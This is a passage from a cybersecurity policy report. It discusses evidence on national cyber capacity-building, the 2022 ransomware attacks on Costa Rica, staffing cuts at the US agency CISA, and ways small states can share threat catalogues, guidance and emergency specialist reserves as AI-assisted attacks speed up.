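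Fifteen teams are a small share of the total, and teams that volunteer for research may be better organised than most. The gap is still plausible, and AI has probably widened it, because a team can now download an open-weight model to sort its reports but has no standard way to tell how many the model sorts wrongly. Even a crude check would help. If a team verifies 50 randomly chosen entries from a data feed by hand and finds ten wrong, the true error rate is probably between 11% and 33%. That is precise enough to decide whether to phone owners based on that feed, and two people could do the check in a day or two.

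### Does more capacity lead to better security?

*Cybersecurity Capacity-Building: Cross-National Benefits and International Divides* (2021), by Creese, Dutton and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere, is the main cross-national study. It uses field research from 73 countries. The researchers' centre and its partners discussed each country's cybersecurity capacity with officials, companies and other groups, and rated it on a five-stage scale from "start-up" to "dynamic". Most of the countries were at a low stage. Countries with more capacity had better outcomes, even after the researchers allowed for other differences, such as wealth.

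The result is encouraging, but the outcomes mainly concern how well a country's people, businesses and government use the internet. An agency would most like to know whether capacity reduces the number of organisations hackers break into. Countries with more capacity also differ in other ways. A competent government may have both a good cyber agency and thriving online services, and controlling for wealth would only partly remove that bias. Bias can also make capacity look less useful than it is, because governments often invest after a disaster. If researchers had compared attacks and spending in Costa Rica around 2022, they would have found that more spending went with more attacks.

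The study also predates capable AI agents. Its findings probably still apply to basics such as laws and trained staff, but they are little help in judging how much capacity a state needs when attacks take only hours.

Evidence on capacity-building aid is thinner. Donors pay for training, equipment and advice on laws, and public evaluations mostly count the people trained, the laws drafted and the teams founded. No controlled trial of such aid appears to exist. A donor with money for 20 national teams could run one cheaply by choosing ten at random to help this year and helping the other ten next year. It could then use outside scans to compare how fast owners in each group closed exposed systems. With ten countries in each group, the trial would detect only a large effect, but a donor would still want to know whether there was one.

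The closest thing to such evidence is the 2018 campaign about the internet's address system. It had no control group, but it suggests that many national teams can pass on a specific, well-explained request.

### Costa Rica's emergency

Costa Rica set up a national incident response team in 2012 and adopted a national cyber security strategy in 2017. In April 2022 the ransomware group Conti broke into its finance ministry. According to the security company AdvIntel, the attackers got in on 11 April with stolen login details for the ministry's VPN and copied about 670 gigabytes of data within five days. The ministry had to shut down its tax and customs platforms. Importers went back to paper forms and email, and some of the systems stayed offline until June.

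Conti attacked almost 30 public bodies and raised its ransom demand from $10 million to $20 million, which the government refused to pay. Rodrigo Chaves took office as president on 8 May and declared a national emergency the same day, making Costa Rica the first country to do so over a ransomware attack. The declaration let the government buy equipment and services faster than ordinary rules allow. At the end of May another group, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals. Staff switched to paper and had to reschedule thousands of appointments.

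The government had the team and the strategy, but it lacked spare staff, money it could spend at short notice, and a way to make dozens of separate institutions protect themselves before an attack. The emergency declaration supplied the money and some of the authority, but only three weeks after the attack. Foreign help arrived quickly. Spain supplied anti-ransomware software, and the United States, Israel and Microsoft helped with the response. In 2023 the United States promised $25 million to strengthen the country's defences.

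It is hard to tell whether that aid worked. In November 2024 ransomware hit RECOPE, the state fuel company. The attack shows that gaps remained, but RECOPE switched to manual sales and kept fuel flowing, and the American experts it called in arrived within days. Two attacks, one before the aid and one after, are too few to judge by, particularly since they hit different organisations.

Speed is the most outdated feature of the Conti attack. The group needed about five days in the finance ministry's network, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was 15.4 hours. A team that might have caught Conti on the third day would need to catch an attacker that fast during the first evening.

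### CISA's shrinking staff

At the start of 2025, the United States had more of almost everything in the first table than any other country. According to CyberScoop, CISA had 3,387 employees before President Trump's inauguration and 2,389 by mid-December, a fall of 29%. In March 2026 the acting director, Nick Andersen, told Congress that staff numbers had fallen again during a shutdown of CISA's parent department, as the trade publication MeriTalk reported, but he gave no new figure. GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities* dates the shutdown from 14 February to 30 April.

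| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3,387 | Employees |
| December 2025 | 2,389 | Employees |
| June 2026 | About 2,200 | Employees |
| June 2026 | About 2,800 | Employees the Homeland Security secretary was aiming for |
| Budget for 2026 | 3,732 | Positions |
| Budget request for 2027 | 2,865 | Positions |
| November 2026 | About 400 | Candidates in hiring or security clearance |
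| November 2026 | At least 600 | Further hires planned |

The June figures come from Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure*. Daily Security Review is a minor trade site, but its estimate of 2,200 is consistent with Andersen's testimony.

Officials changed their account of CISA's staffing as the workforce shrank. In January Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director, told a House committee that "we have the staff that we need", as Cybersecurity Dive reported, but would not say whether CISA had studied the question. He also put attrition for the year at 7.5%, or about 250 people. Nearly 1,000 had left, so his figure presumably excluded layoffs and buyouts. In June the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told the House, "We don't have the personnel", according to The Record's *DHS chief says president has met with likely CISA nominee*.

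The administration is trying to hire staff and cut CISA's budget at the same time. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the 2027 budget request would remove $386 million and 867 positions. AFCEA gives the resulting total as $2.49 billion, about 13% less than before. Since so many posts are empty, most of the 867 positions are probably vacant, and CISA could still grow under the request, but not as much as it plans. If it made all 1,000 planned hires in the table and none of June's 2,200 employees left, CISA would have 3,200 employees, which is 335 more than the request allows but still fewer than in January 2025.

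Headcount also understates the loss. The employees who left were mainly senior career officials, according to *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026), a press release from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and critic of the cuts. A new analyst can learn the systems in a few months, but when a regional adviser leaves after ten years, the agency loses the contacts they built. The budget request would further reduce the number of these advisers.

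Meanwhile, CISA's work has grown to include the new patching deadlines and Gold Eagle. *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) also lists a new regulation on incident reporting and a new structure for working with industry. In October, however, the White House left CISA out of its latest AI security project, as Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.

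The agency has also had no Senate-confirmed director since January 2025. Mullin expected rebuilding to take about 12 months, possibly longer, after a director is confirmed, according to a letter to Congress's watchdog published by Representative Walkinshaw's office (2026). The current nominee, Mike LoSapio of the data company Palantir, faces opposition from both parties, and the national cyber director, who coordinates policy in the White House, is also leaving (Sabin, 2026, *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*). The NCSC expects attackers to have open-weight models on a par with GPT-6.2 Astra during 2027, and a 12-month rebuild would last until December of that year even if the Senate confirmed LoSapio this month.

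On 2 December two House subcommittees heard evidence on AI-enabled attacks at a hearing listed as the House Oversight Committee's *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026). Nick Leiserson, of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, asked Congress to "shore up our institutions" in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026). Much of the debate was about the AI companies. Morgan Plummer, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted them to test models for dangerous hacking ability before release and report serious incidents to federal regulators. Eric Burlison, a Republican, wanted to know first where existing laws fell short, and doubted the value of rules that take two or three years to write, according to Johnson's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026). Plummer's proposal may well be right, but the government would need staff to read the reports, and the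 kind of staff who can do that have been leaving.

Nobody has measured what the cuts did to American security. CISA's October strategy includes a review of whether its capabilities are sufficient (Starks (2026), in *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years*). A bill from House Democrats would require a fuller assessment, covering incident response, support for state and local governments, and the risks from AI (Starks (2026), in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*). Publishing the number of ransomware notices CISA has sent each month since 2024, and how long each took to reach its recipient, would be a quicker test.

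### What a small agency can borrow

A national team of six people might receive a free scan report listing 3,000 exposed systems in the country. At 13 minutes a call, phoning every owner would take 650 hours. But the team can compare the report with CISA's KEV catalogue, which is also free, and might find that attackers are known to use the flaws in only 60 of the systems. Finding the contacts for those 60 and calling them would take about 14 hours, so two people could do it in one working day.

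Other states' priority lists are less useful for local software. CISA's catalogue may never include a flaw in a tax program that only one small country uses. The catalogue also depends on American staffing. According to MeriTalk, the budget request would abolish 120 of the 145 posts in the division that handles partnerships, including offices for international engagement. A small agency could still download the catalogue but might have nobody in Washington to ask about it.

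Guidance is the easiest thing for a small state to borrow. The Isle of Man and Ireland both issued statements on Mythos Preview without testing it themselves. A small state can also adopt another country's certification scheme or share technical staff with its neighbours. Regional associations already do some of this, for example by passing on warnings and running joint exercises.

Pooling works less well for AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the leading models multiplies by two to three and a half each year. At that rate, ten states that pooled enough money to train one leading model would need about ten times as much to train another two or three years later. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore separate training a model from running one. A group of small states could afford shared machines to run an open-weight model, and so keep sensitive data at home. The two also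 point out that much of the near-term risk lies in how organisations deploy and contain AI systems, and any agency can learn to advise on that without owning a frontier model.

A state cannot borrow legal powers from another state. It can use a foreign law as a template, but its parliament still has to pass its own version, and this can be slow. Portugal, for example, put NIS2 into national law 17 months late. Until the law passes, a cyber agency can work through regulators that already have powers, such as a central bank that can instruct banks.

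Emergency staff are an awkward case, because Costa Rica did manage to borrow some. The NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting British critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. If each incident kept three people busy for two weeks, that would be full-time work for about 27 people. At the same rate, a country of five million would have about 14 incidents a year and need only two people on average. But if attackers hit 30 institutions at once, as in Costa Rica, it would need 90 people for two weeks. No small country can keep 88 spare specialists on standby, which is a good reason to share a reserve. The EU's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, created a reserve of private companies that member states can call on.

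A shared reserve of specialists works as long as emergencies rarely coincide. If each of ten countries has a 5% chance of a crisis in any month, independently of the others, two or more will need the reserve at the same time in about 9% of months. If better attack tools raise each country's chance to 30%, that figure rises to 85%. The crises would not be independent, because a new open-weight model reaches attackers in every country on the same day. The countries that lend specialists may then need all of them at home.

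The visiting specialists also need somebody local who knows which server runs the customs system, whose permission is needed to switch it off, and whom to call at night. A small country has an advantage here. If it has 30 hospitals and a dozen power and water companies, one official can phone all of them in under ten hours, and could do so twice a year to check that the numbers still work.
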